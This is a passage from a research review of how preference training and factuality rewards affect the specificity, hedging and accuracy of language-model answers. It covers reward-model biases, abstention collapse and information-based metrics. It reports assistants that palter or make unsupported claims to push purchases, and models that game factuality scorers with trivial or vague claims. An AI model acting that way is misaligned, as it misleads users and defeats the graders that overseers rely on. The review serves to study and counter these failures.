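The figures for empty rhetoric and weasel words depend on a judgement that people find difficult. Liang and colleagues had ten participants judge each form of bullshit in each of 30 scenarios. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

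The o3-mini judge matched the majority in 83.3% of cases for weasel words, but most replies contained weasel words, so a judge that always answered "yes" would also have scored well. In a second study, participants agreed with the judge 89% to 96% of the time, but they had read its reasoning first, which probably influenced them. The rise in definite claims about unspecified features is firmer evidence, because the product lists show exactly what information the assistant had.

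The increases were smaller outside the shopping task. In 2,400 scenarios covering 100 assistant roles, from selling cars to giving financial advice, each form of bullshit rose by between 7.9% and 9.9% after training. On political questions, weasel words rose by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%.

The researchers also put political questions to five widely used models. Weasel words were the most common form, appearing in 36% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 83% (GPT-4o-mini) of answers to questions of political opinion. Adding a left- or right-leaning viewpoint to the prompt raised the rate of empty rhetoric in Llama 3.3 70B from 4% to 36%. The researchers had no versions of these models from before preference training, so they couldn't show that the training caused the wording. A phrase such as "some economists argue" may also be the most accurate wording for a disputed question.

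### Which forms harmed users

Liang and colleagues then estimated how much each form affected the choices people made after talking to the shopping assistant. The figures below show the change in a choice's value to the person who made it when one form was present and the other three stayed the same. A negative number means a worse choice.

| Form | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
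| Empty rhetoric | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Paltering became much more harmful after training. Empty rhetoric didn't make choices worse at either stage, and weasel words did so only before training.

These estimates are evidence against treating vague wording as the main danger of preference training, at least in shopping. An empty sentence about style and charm gives a buyer no particular reason to choose the wrong product, but a selective truth may. However, the estimates separate vague wording from paltering (misleading people with selective truths), and the two often occur together. If a reply uses weasel words to make a misleading suggestion, the harm may be counted under paltering. The estimates also leave out the harm a vague answer does to someone who needed a particular fact and never looked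 for it elsewhere.

### Rewards for leaving out doubt

Reward models treat hedges very differently from broad claims. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which an open reward model scored only the beginnings of replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, compared with 0.82 for openings that stressed certainty ("I'm certain it's") and −1.86 for hedged openings ("I think it's").

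Under the usual formula for preferences, a gap of 5.89 between a plain and a hedged answer means the reward model predicts that people will choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. People's bias was far smaller. In the datasets used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. The figures aren't directly comparable because these were full texts rather than just openings, but raters' slight dislike of hedging seems to have become a heavy penalty in the reward model.

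Zhou and colleagues also found that, in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, versions without preference training used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the preference-trained versions did the reverse. This shift could mislead readers. In a trivia game, 25 participants saw only the opening words of each reply. They relied on plain replies nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on replies that stressed certainty, but looked up the answer for about 90% of hedged ones.

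The penalty on hedges has persisted in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one from the 2024 study and one that led a major benchmark. They used complete answers to questions in mathematics and general knowledge, and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some of them. A good reward model should rank the four kinds of answer in this order:

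right and direct ≥ right but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five instead favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

The reward models had information that could have improved their rankings. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal numbers that separated hedged from direct answers, and removed it. The models then favoured direct answers on questions where they could identify the right answer, and favoured hedged answers where they couldn't. Their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

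Some kinds of reward may favour uncertainty instead. *RewardExplainer* (2026) lists "quantified uncertainty" among the features that may make an answer seem more credible to one reward model without improving it. A doubt expressed as a number may look more rigorous than "I'm not sure". In work on image captions, *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) penalises excessive hedging because a model could use it to exploit a judge that checks individual claims. Each hedge beyond an allowance that grows with the caption's length multiplies the reward by about 0.905. When the reward comes from checking facts, developers may have to discourage hedges that ordinary preference training would already punish.

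### Assured but empty answers

These results suggest that preference training could both discourage models from expressing doubt and reward answers with little content. The two effects are compatible because a claim can be vague without being hedged. Together they would produce answers that sound confident but tell the reader little, such as "Peiper is an accomplished Australian cyclist with a distinguished career" in reply to a question about his home state.

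The evidence is stronger for the penalty on hedges than for the reward for low content. The penalty appeared in several reward models and in tests that changed little except the hedge. The evidence on low content is mainly the 61% skew, which lists or coverage might explain.

The shopping assistant fits the idea only partly. Its empty rhetoric increased and its admissions of ignorance nearly disappeared, as expected. But its weasel words also increased, although they include hedges, which one would expect to decrease. Training for satisfaction may remove doubt that disappoints the customer but keep doubt that makes an unsupported claim sound reasonable. For example, Llama 3 8B was asked about televisions with HDR, a feature missing from all three lists. Before training, it replied that it didn't have the information, though it still recommended one of the sets. After training, it replied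 that two were "likely to have HDR capability", which still expresses doubt but encourages a purchase.

In the shopping results, most of the trained model's claims about unspecified features were definite, and paltering and unverified claims increased the most, so these results also don't show that assured answers were usually empty. A customer who wants to hear "yes" may prefer a specific unsupported answer to a vague one. Assured but empty answers may be more common where a false detail is easy to spot, or where no particular answer would please the user, but these experiments didn't compare such settings.

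Changing the prompt can also move the two features in different directions. When Liang and colleagues told models to reason before answering, empty rhetoric increased, by 20.9% in GPT-4o-mini, while weasel words decreased in most models. The experiment involved no training, so it isn't evidence about what preference training rewards.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

If reward models favour broad answers, an obvious remedy is to penalise breadth. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how a remedy of this kind can go wrong. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with one of the reward models that had penalised hedges in the study by Fein and colleagues, and subtracted a penalty for length:

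reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100)

With λ at 8, an answer gains 2.72 points by being 34 tokens shorter. They trained the model four times at each of three settings of λ, with these average results:

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
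| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate when it had to produce an answer itself. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedging adds words, and that reward models treat the resulting directness as quality. The experiment measured confidence as the probability the model gave for its own answer, so it doesn't show whether the answers became more or less vague.

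A bias in a reward model doesn't always pass to the assistant. This reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, but training with it alone (the column without a penalty) left the model's confidence and trivia accuracy almost unchanged.

Part of the reason is that training responds to the size of a difference in reward, which skew ignores. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. If training then reaches its ideal result, the odds of a vague answer over a specific one become:

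new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward ÷ β)

Suppose a model gives the vague answer 20% of the time, and β is 0.05. That share rises to about 23% if the vague answer scores 0.01 higher, and to about 65% if it scores 0.1 higher. Both cases would count the same toward skew, so a skew of 61% could reflect a large change in the assistant or hardly any.

More generally, Lamparth and colleagues prove that a test that scores a fixed set of answers can't always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, because the trained model will write different answers from those in the test. In their proof, four cases give identical test results, but the correction succeeds in only two, and in one of those it also strengthens another bias. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to rule out a shift. Fein and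 colleagues found that after developers curated training data to stop reward models favouring long answers, several newer models favoured short wrong answers over long right ones.

The counter-examples against vagueness have the same limit, since Bharadwaj and colleagues tested them only on fixed pairs. A reward model that penalises broad answers might lead an assistant to give details it knows, but it might also lead it to invent them, especially since the penalty on hedges would discourage the assistant from admitting doubt. Lamparth and colleagues report that an independent audit found that the reward model in their experiment rewarded invented supporting details. To find out which happens, researchers would have to train an assistant with the corrected reward model and measure the specificity, hedging and accuracy of its answers.

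## Whether training for accuracy makes answers emptier

Developers can also reward a model for facts that a checker confirms, rather than for answers that people prefer. A wrong birthplace for Allan Peiper would then lower the reward even if readers liked the answer. But a model can avoid errors by saying less, and a reward based only on what the answer contains doesn't penalize omissions.

### Why precision favours thin answers

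If the reward is factual precision, an answer with one correct fact scores 1.0, while an answer with 50 facts, five of them wrong, scores 0.9, even though it gives the reader 45 correct facts.

Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true, so adding a claim lowers the expected score if that claim is less likely to be true than the average claim already there. For example, if the claims in a biography are 95% likely to be true on average, adding one that is 90% likely to be true lowers the expected score. A model that maximized expected precision would keep only the claim it was most sure of, which might be that Peiper was a cyclist.

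In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an even harsher, all-or-nothing reward, which was 1 if every sentence in the answer had support and 0 otherwise. If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of support, a one-sentence answer gets the reward 95% of the time, a ten-sentence answer 60% and a twenty-sentence answer 36%. Under this reward, the average number of factual sentences per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7 for Qwen3-4B, and from 19.4 to 8.6 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

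*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Baidu, reports a similar loss when the only factual reward came from a model that scored how likely each claim was to be true. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, Qwen2.5-14B's precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724, but its recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369. On two other benchmarks recall hardly changed, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 37% and 15% of the time. A steady number of true claims therefore doesn't guarantee that answers remain as useful.

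### Meta's reward for accurate, detailed answers

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, tried to make long answers more accurate without making them less detailed. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering. To check accuracy they used VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into verifiable claims and compares each with web search results. The original program could take minutes per answer, so they built a version that took less than five seconds and used it to score answers during training.

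A model rewarded for factual accuracy alone learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. In another early experiment, the model failed differently. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were "not readily available", and offered a large number of correct facts about immigration law instead.

The reply about Wildes makes many claims and most are supported, but nearly all of them would fit any other immigration lawyer. A reader could see that the model produced little that was specific to him. A scorer that only counted supported claims would still give the reply a high score, which would hide the gap in the model's knowledge.

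To prevent both failures, Chen and colleagues proposed a reward with three parts:

F ÷ (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if judged better than a reference answer, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims. The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second part rewards detail, with a smaller increase for each further claim. For the third part, a language model compares the answer with one from the model before training, which should expose replies that stray from the question. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third parts count.

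The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | n/a |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
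| Precision and judge (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

In the main result, the hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported claims rose by 23%. The model that achieved this was trained with only the precision and judge terms of the reward. The term meant to encourage detail had a weight (λ) of 0, so it did not cause the increase in detail.

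In this table, even precision alone increased the number of supported claims, unlike in the early experiments. The 1 added to the denominator may be part of the reason. One certain fact scores 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5, while 45 correct facts out of 50 score 45 ÷ 51, or 0.88. A new claim raises the expected score if its chance of being true is greater than the current score, so a very short answer gains from almost any reasonable addition.

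Answers did become thinner in the stage before this one. To prepare the model, Chen and colleagues had it answer each question ten times and trained it on the answer with the highest precision. Precision rose by 10.9 points, but the number of supported claims per answer fell by a quarter, to 17.5, evidently because the most precise answers tended to be thinner.

Rewarding detail without the judge made answers emptier in another way. The model's answers were the most accurate in the table and had 63% more supported claims than before training, but GPT-4o rated them lowest. The researchers found that the model had added true but general statements that were less relevant to the question.

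### What the judge has to catch

The first two parts of Meta's reward count every correct claim equally. FActScore has the same weakness, which the CORE study exploited with biographies made up of trivial claims. In Meta's reward, only the judge can penalize a claim such as "He has a name".

Padding can also add more to the score than the judge can withhold. An answer with 14 supported claims out of 20 scores 14 ÷ 21, or 0.667, on the first part. Ten trivial truths raise that to 24 ÷ 31, or 0.774. The gain of 0.107 is more than the 0.1 that the judge can withhold, so padding would raise the total score in this case even if the judge always detected it. Meta's main model doesn't seem to have learned to pad its answers much, since GPT-4o picked them slightly more often than the original model's. Training can reinforce only what a model happens to write, and ordinary models may seldom write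 long runs of trivia.

Language models may also be unreliable judges of whether an answer is empty, since the general models tested on vague and specific answers disagreed with people about vagueness. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its experiments often produced models that avoided errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. To counter this, the researchers rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. They suspect that the judge still chose the shorter, more accurate answers because the longer ones contained so many errors.

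In independent tests, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) also found irrelevant claims after ordinary training. When they retrained a model with Meta's reward for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, 36% of its biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. The reward isn't the only cause, because removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method they compared that gave long answers.

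Amatya and colleagues didn't reproduce Meta's gains either. On biographies, precision rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer. But they used a tenth of the original amount of training and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so we can't infer much from their run about what the full method can do.

### Checklists of what an answer should contain

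A more direct remedy is to specify what a good answer should contain. Wang and colleagues had language models write a checklist of required and optional points for each question, and rewarded answers for covering them. They also tested a version of Meta's reward that replaced precision with their all-or-nothing test of support. The coverage scores below run from 0 to 1 and depend mainly on the required points.

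| Reward | Qwen3-4B: fully supported answers | Qwen3-4B: coverage | DeepSeek 8B: fully supported answers | DeepSeek 8B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21% | 0.46 | 21% | 0.36 |
| Support only | 41% | 0.33 | 51% | 0.16 |
| Version of Meta's reward | 31% | 0.42 | 50% | 0.22 |
| Support, checklist and judge | 27% | 0.50 | 38% | 0.46 |
| Checklist only | 10% | 0.55 | 15% | 0.53 |

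Only the rewards that included a checklist raised coverage. The modified version of Meta's reward lowered coverage in both models, though its all-or-nothing test makes it harsher than the original. A sensible checklist would give no credit for "He has a name", since no question requires it. But a vague claim might still earn credit if the judge accepted "he took on important cases" as covering a point about a particular case.

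A checklist can also include facts that the model doesn't know. When the checklist was the only reward, fully supported answers became much rarer, presumably because the model invented material to cover the points. The Baidu researchers reduced this problem by sampling eight of the original model's answers to each question and building the checklist from the important claims that Wikipedia supported. Training with this checklist and the truthfulness score together raised precision on LongWiki to 0.552 and recall to 0.681, both above their starting levels. With the truthfulness score alone, recall had fallen to 0.369, so that model was probably leaving out much that it could have said correctly.

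*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a reward for answers based on retrieved documents. The reward compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so that training never reinforces copied or empty sentences.

### When a vague answer earns more than a specific one

For questions with one short answer, the incentive can be worked out exactly. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ, which now stands for the penalty and not for the weight on detail. A model whose specific answer is right with probability p can expect:

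p − λ(1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p > λ ÷ (1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 4, if it is more than 80% sure. The rule goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1970.

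Now add a vague answer that is right with probability 0.95 and earns credit v when it is. Its expected reward is 0.95v − 0.05λ. The specific answer earns more when:

p > 0.95(v + λ) ÷ (1 + λ)

| Penalty λ | Confidence needed to beat abstaining | To beat a vague answer with v = 0.4 | To beat a vague answer with v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.665 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.836 | 0.95 |

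If the grader gives "Australia" full credit, "Victoria" has a higher expected score only if the model assigns it a probability above the 95% it assigns to "Australia". Its probabilities would then be inconsistent, because anywhere in Victoria is also in Australia. The specific answer can therefore at best tie with the vague one, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer.

If the partial credit v is 0.4, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 4 more than doubles the confidence a model needs to justify giving the specific answer. A developer who raises the penalty to stop a model from inventing states will therefore also push it towards naming only the country.

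If a model is 60% sure of Victoria, the specific answer has an expected score of 0.2 at a penalty of 1, compared with 0.33 for "Australia" and 0 for abstaining. The model should therefore answer "Australia", or "Victoria" if the vague option isn't available. Lowering v to 0.2 makes "Victoria" the better answer, because "Australia" is then worth only 0.14. Abstaining beats the vague answer only if v is below λ ÷ 19, or about 0.05 at a penalty of 1. Even a small reward for vagueness can therefore lead a model to give a vague answer instead of saying "I don't know".

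These calculations describe the best choice for a model that can accurately estimate its chance of being right. Several recent experiments let models either answer or openly abstain, and gave no separate credit for a vague answer.

### Rewarding, ignoring and penalising abstention

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The training method samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score above average, so they become more likely. A correct answer in the group raises the average, so training favours abstaining less.

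They compared this neutral treatment of abstention with a half-point penalty and a half-point reward for abstaining. In theory, answering should score better on average than abstaining when the model's confidence is above 25% with the penalty, 50% with neutral treatment and 75% with the reward. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The share correct is what remains after subtracting wrong answers and abstentions.

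| Score for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

Abstention became more common as its reward increased, which the theory predicts. Compared with penalizing abstention, treating it neutrally cut wrong answers substantially and lowered correct answers by only about one point. Rewarding abstention cut wrong answers a little further but lowered correct answers by six points.

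The model trained with neutral treatment of abstentions has the best overall score, partly because that score also counts abstentions as 0. If each abstention earned half a point, the model rewarded for abstaining would lead by 51.6 to 49.2.

When abstaining was penalized as heavily as a wrong answer, the model almost stopped abstaining and got 60.3% of the questions right and 39.5% wrong. On a set of questions that hardly any method could answer, the model with the neutral reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model with the full penalty for abstaining gave almost nothing but wrong answers.

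### Collapse into constant abstention

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) showed that penalizing errors can teach a model to refuse questions it can answer.

Suppose a model faces equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right. With a penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer, a value from their simulations, answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The model should answer the easy questions and refuse the hard ones. But if training mostly shifts one general tendency to answer, the large losses on hard questions make the model less likely to answer the easy ones too.

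Recovery is difficult because training has little effect on a model that has nearly stopped answering. If the model answers with probability a, both the reward's push on that tendency and the pull back towards the original model are multiplied by a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Meanwhile, the model's average reward has risen from a negative value towards 0, so a developer watching only the reward would see steady improvement.

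Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a training mix in which answering every question lost points overall. They followed 500 questions that the model usually got right. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The model kept answering in matching runs that ignored the rewards from hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

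One remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, with rewards for both correctness and calibration. After training, the developer sets a confidence threshold below which the system abstains. With this method, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because its penalty was only 1 and answering probably didn't lose reward on average on its training data. That explanation fits the runs with retrieved documents, where Llama started with slightly more right answers than wrong ones. It fits less well for Qwen2.5 7B without documents, which started with 31% right and 48% wrong and still answered about a third of the questions after training. Perhaps the model could judge each question separately enough that losses on hard questions didn't stop it from answering easier ones.

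### Where penalties began to change behaviour

In *Honesty Is a Race* (November 2026), Bottman and Oblomkov predicted the turning point from a model's accuracy before training. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right on 70.1% of the school mathematics problems that it tried. By Chow's rule, answering everything scores worse on average than answering nothing when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.701 ÷ 0.299, or 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps with penalties above and below that value.

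| Penalty | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstained on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

With a penalty of 2.93 for wrong answers, the model kept answering, contrary to the prediction. Within 40 steps, its accuracy had risen past the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile again. With a penalty of 9.38, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77% to 80% before it stopped answering. It then abstained even on problems it had solved eight times out of eight before training.

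The change therefore came somewhere between penalties of 2.93 and 9.38 for this model, though only one run used the lower value. The turning point depends on how often the model is right and how quickly it improves, so it would be different for another model or set of questions.

### From abstention to vague answers

TruthRL and the mathematics runs support one assumption behind the calculations about vague answers, that models shift towards whichever kind of response earns more reward. These results can't confirm the thresholds of 0.95 and 0.665, because none of the models could earn a fixed amount of credit for a less specific answer.

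Other runs by Bottman and Oblomkov are closer in one respect, since the easy response earned a positive reward. In a logic task, a model always earned a fixed reward for claiming that a conclusion followed from some rules. When it didn't follow, saying so earned more, but only if the model also gave a supporting list that a checker accepted. In nine pairs of runs, the easy claim earned more on average at the start. Five of the nine models trained with the checker still ended up mostly giving the harder, correct response. When the harder response instead earned a random reward with the same starting average, all nine models settled on the easy claim. If vague answers work the same way, checking details may help a model improve until specific answers earn more reward than vague ones. But the easy claim in this task was false, whereas a vague answer is usually true.

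The risk of collapse may also differ. A model can learn "I don't know" as a single habit because it fits any question, but "Australia" fits only some cyclists, so the model needs some idea of who Peiper is to use it. A generic reply such as "an accomplished rider with a distinguished career" is more like "I don't know". If training rewarded it even slightly, it could spread to questions that the model can answer well, though these experiments didn't test that.

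The effect of training depends heavily on how the grader treats vague answers. If a question asks for a state and the model answers "Australia", a grader with only three labels has to mark the answer correct, wrong or an abstention. Marking it wrong or an abstention gives the model no credit for knowing the country. If the grader marks it correct, some of the fall in wrong answers after training could come from vaguer answers rather than from the model knowing more or openly admitting ignorance more often.

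## How the information in an answer can be measured

To do more than mark "Australia" correct or wrong, a grader must measure how much information the answer gives. No measure taken from the answer alone can show whether the model lacked a more specific answer or was being careful, because a model that knows only the country and one that could have named Victoria may give the same reply. A tester can still use a low score to decide where to ask further questions. Researchers have tried counting correct claims, important claims and hedging words, and measuring the share of expected content that an answer covers.

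### Counting correct claims

The simplest measure is the number of claims in an answer. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) measures informativeness this way, counting every atomic claim whether or not it is correct. An invented date of birth therefore adds as much to the count as the real one, though the paper reports accuracy separately.

F1@K combines accuracy and quantity in one number. Jerry Wei and colleagues proposed it in 2024 with SAFE, the checker that compares claims with search results. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, give the formulas, in which S is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims:

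P = S ÷ T

R = min(S ÷ K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

P is factual precision. R is recall, which rises with each supported claim up to K, the number that researchers decide is enough. The combined score is low if either P or R is low, and 0 if no claim is supported.

Suppose three models write a biography of the same person and K is 20. Answer A contains ten trivial claims, such as "he has a name", and all are true. Answer B contains 12 claims, most of them specific, and ten are true. Answer C contains 40 claims of mixed quality, and 24 are true.

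| Answer | True claims | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trivial | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B, careful | 10 of 12 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| C, long | 24 of 40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Both precision and F1@20 rank the trivial answer above the careful one. A and B have the same number of true claims, so their recall is the same, and B scores lower because of its two errors. This is true for any K. K does affect the rank of C, which comes second to A if K is 16 and first if K is 17.

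Researchers choose K in different ways. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use the median number of claims in the answers. The choice is easier in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), where one task gives the model a list of claims and asks it to include all of them and nothing else. K is the length of that list. Only claims on the list count towards recall, so adding "he has a name" doesn't raise recall unless the list includes it.

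Li and colleagues at Baidu write that an answer gets a high F1@K only if it is highly factual and detailed enough. But A would score a perfect 1 if it made 20 trivial claims instead of ten. Amatya and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in ordinary training, where Meta's reward for accurate, detailed answers rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography.

F1@K also encourages guessing. As long as an answer has fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S ÷ (T + K), so adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being true is more than half the current score. For B, any claim with a better than 31% chance of being true would do this, whereas raising expected precision would take a claim with a better than 83% chance. A model trained on F1@K could therefore raise its score by adding details that are more likely false than true.

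### Weighting claims by information

Scoring each true claim by its information in bits changes the order. Suppose that A's trivial claims carry 0.1 bits each, that eight of B's true claims carry 8 bits each and the other two 1 bit each, and that C's true claims carry 2 bits each. If no claim repeats another, the totals are as follows.

| Answer | Bits in true claims | Minus 2 bits per error | Minus 4 bits per error |
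|---|---|---|---|
| A, trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, careful | 66 | 62 | 58 |
| C, long | 48 | 16 | −16 |

B now leads, and A comes last unless the penalty for errors is large enough to push C below it. This order depends on the number of bits assumed per claim. If C's true claims carried 3 bits each, C would have 72 bits and beat B as long as the penalty per error was less than about 0.4 bits.

The weights have to be added into a total, because a ratio can again give a high score to an answer that says very little. *MAD-Fact* (2025) calculates weighted precision, the weight of the true claims divided by the weight of all the claims. It takes its weights from a ranking of facts by importance, but the same formula works with bits. A would still score 100%, since it has 1 bit of true claims and no false ones. B would score 80% if its two false claims carried 8 bits each. Weighted precision penalizes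 some errors more than others but doesn't penalize saying very little, so *MAD-Fact* pairs it with weighted recall.

Of the earlier measures, Selective Abstraction's coverage comes closest to a total in bits, though it compares an edited answer only with the original. CORE uses its weights only to choose which claims to check, and GRANOLA's informativeness score counts steps down a list.

Bits measure how unusual a claim is, so a claim can score well even if it has nothing to do with the question. For example, a biography of Peiper could score well by giving the exact weight of his bicycle in every race.

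### Weighting claims by importance

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether existing scores detect when an answer gets its main point wrong or leaves it out. Its benchmark, VITALERRORS, contains 6,733 queries from six datasets. About 3,000 have a single right answer, and the rest are open-ended, such as requests for a biography.

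GPT-4o answered each query in a paragraph. It then made two altered copies of the paragraph, one without the most important piece of information and one with that piece falsified. Asked which tribe Geronimo belonged to, for example, GPT-4o began the original paragraph by calling him a leader of the Apache. In one copy, it dropped that sentence and started with his role in resisting the US and Mexican armies. In the other, it changed "Apache" to "Sioux".

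The researchers scored all three versions with FActScore and with a measure of recall based on "nuggets", which are points that a good answer should contain according to source documents. They also had GPT-4o label each claim and nugget by its importance to the query, and calculated precision and recall again for only the ones it called vital. These are the average scores for questions with a single answer:

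| Measure | Original | Key point removed | Key point falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision, vital claims only | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall, all nuggets | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Recall, vital nuggets only | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

FActScore fell by only six points when the answer to the question was false, and it rose slightly when the answer was missing. An average paragraph contained 22 claims, of which about four were vital, so one false claim had little effect on the score. The error was easier to see near the start of the paragraph, where the precision of falsified answers was around 60%, but later claims diluted its effect.

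Counting only vital claims made the drop for a falsified answer about four times as large. For a missing answer, counting only vital nuggets made the drop in recall about three times as large. The omission didn't lower precision, even when only vital claims were counted. Like a vague answer, a paragraph about Geronimo that never names his tribe contains no error that would lower precision.

The gains were smaller for open-ended queries. Removing the key point lowered recall by 6 points when all nuggets were counted and by 11 when only vital ones were. The key point of a biography is unclear, and open-ended queries had almost ten vital nuggets each, compared with about three for questions with a single answer.

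Wanner and colleagues also tried a yes-or-no test of whether an answer gets any vital claim wrong. On questions with a single answer, it flagged 90% of the falsified paragraphs but also 45% of the originals. Some of the originals presumably contained errors, but a flag on one paragraph would still be weak evidence of an error. The corresponding test for missing nuggets did worse, flagging 68% of the paragraphs with the key point removed and 54% of the originals.

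The design is partly circular because GPT-4o wrote the answers, selected which point to remove or falsify, and then labelled which claims were vital. Part of the improvement may come from GPT-4o's consistency across these steps, and a reader might disagree about which claims matter. Wanner and colleagues leave open where the weights should come from. They tried weights that decrease steadily down a ranking of the claims, but kept them out of the main measures because such weights assume that each claim always matters more than the next.

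Precision over vital claims also wouldn't penalize the answer "Australia" to a question about Peiper's home state. The claim is true, and a judge might well call it vital because it addresses the question directly. Recall would penalize the answer, provided that the list of nuggets includes Victoria and the judge gives no partial credit.

### Measuring what an answer leaves out

Measuring this kind of recall requires a list of what the answer should contain, and for most questions nobody can write a complete list. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds its list from documents retrieved for the question and measures how many of the relevant and important facts the answer covers.

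Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, also start from a set of background texts. They object that counting supported claims up to K gives no clue to which facts are missing. Their measures produce a list of the missing statements as well as a score:

comprehensiveness = covered statements ÷ (covered statements + missing statements)

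One paper compared three ways to find statements that are in the background texts but missing from an answer. The first splits the answer and the texts into atomic claims, discards irrelevant claims from the texts, and checks which of the rest follow from the answer. The second has a model write questions about the content, answer them once from each text and once from the answer being tested, and compare the results. The third gives a language model the question, the texts and the answer together and asks what the answer covers and what it lacks.

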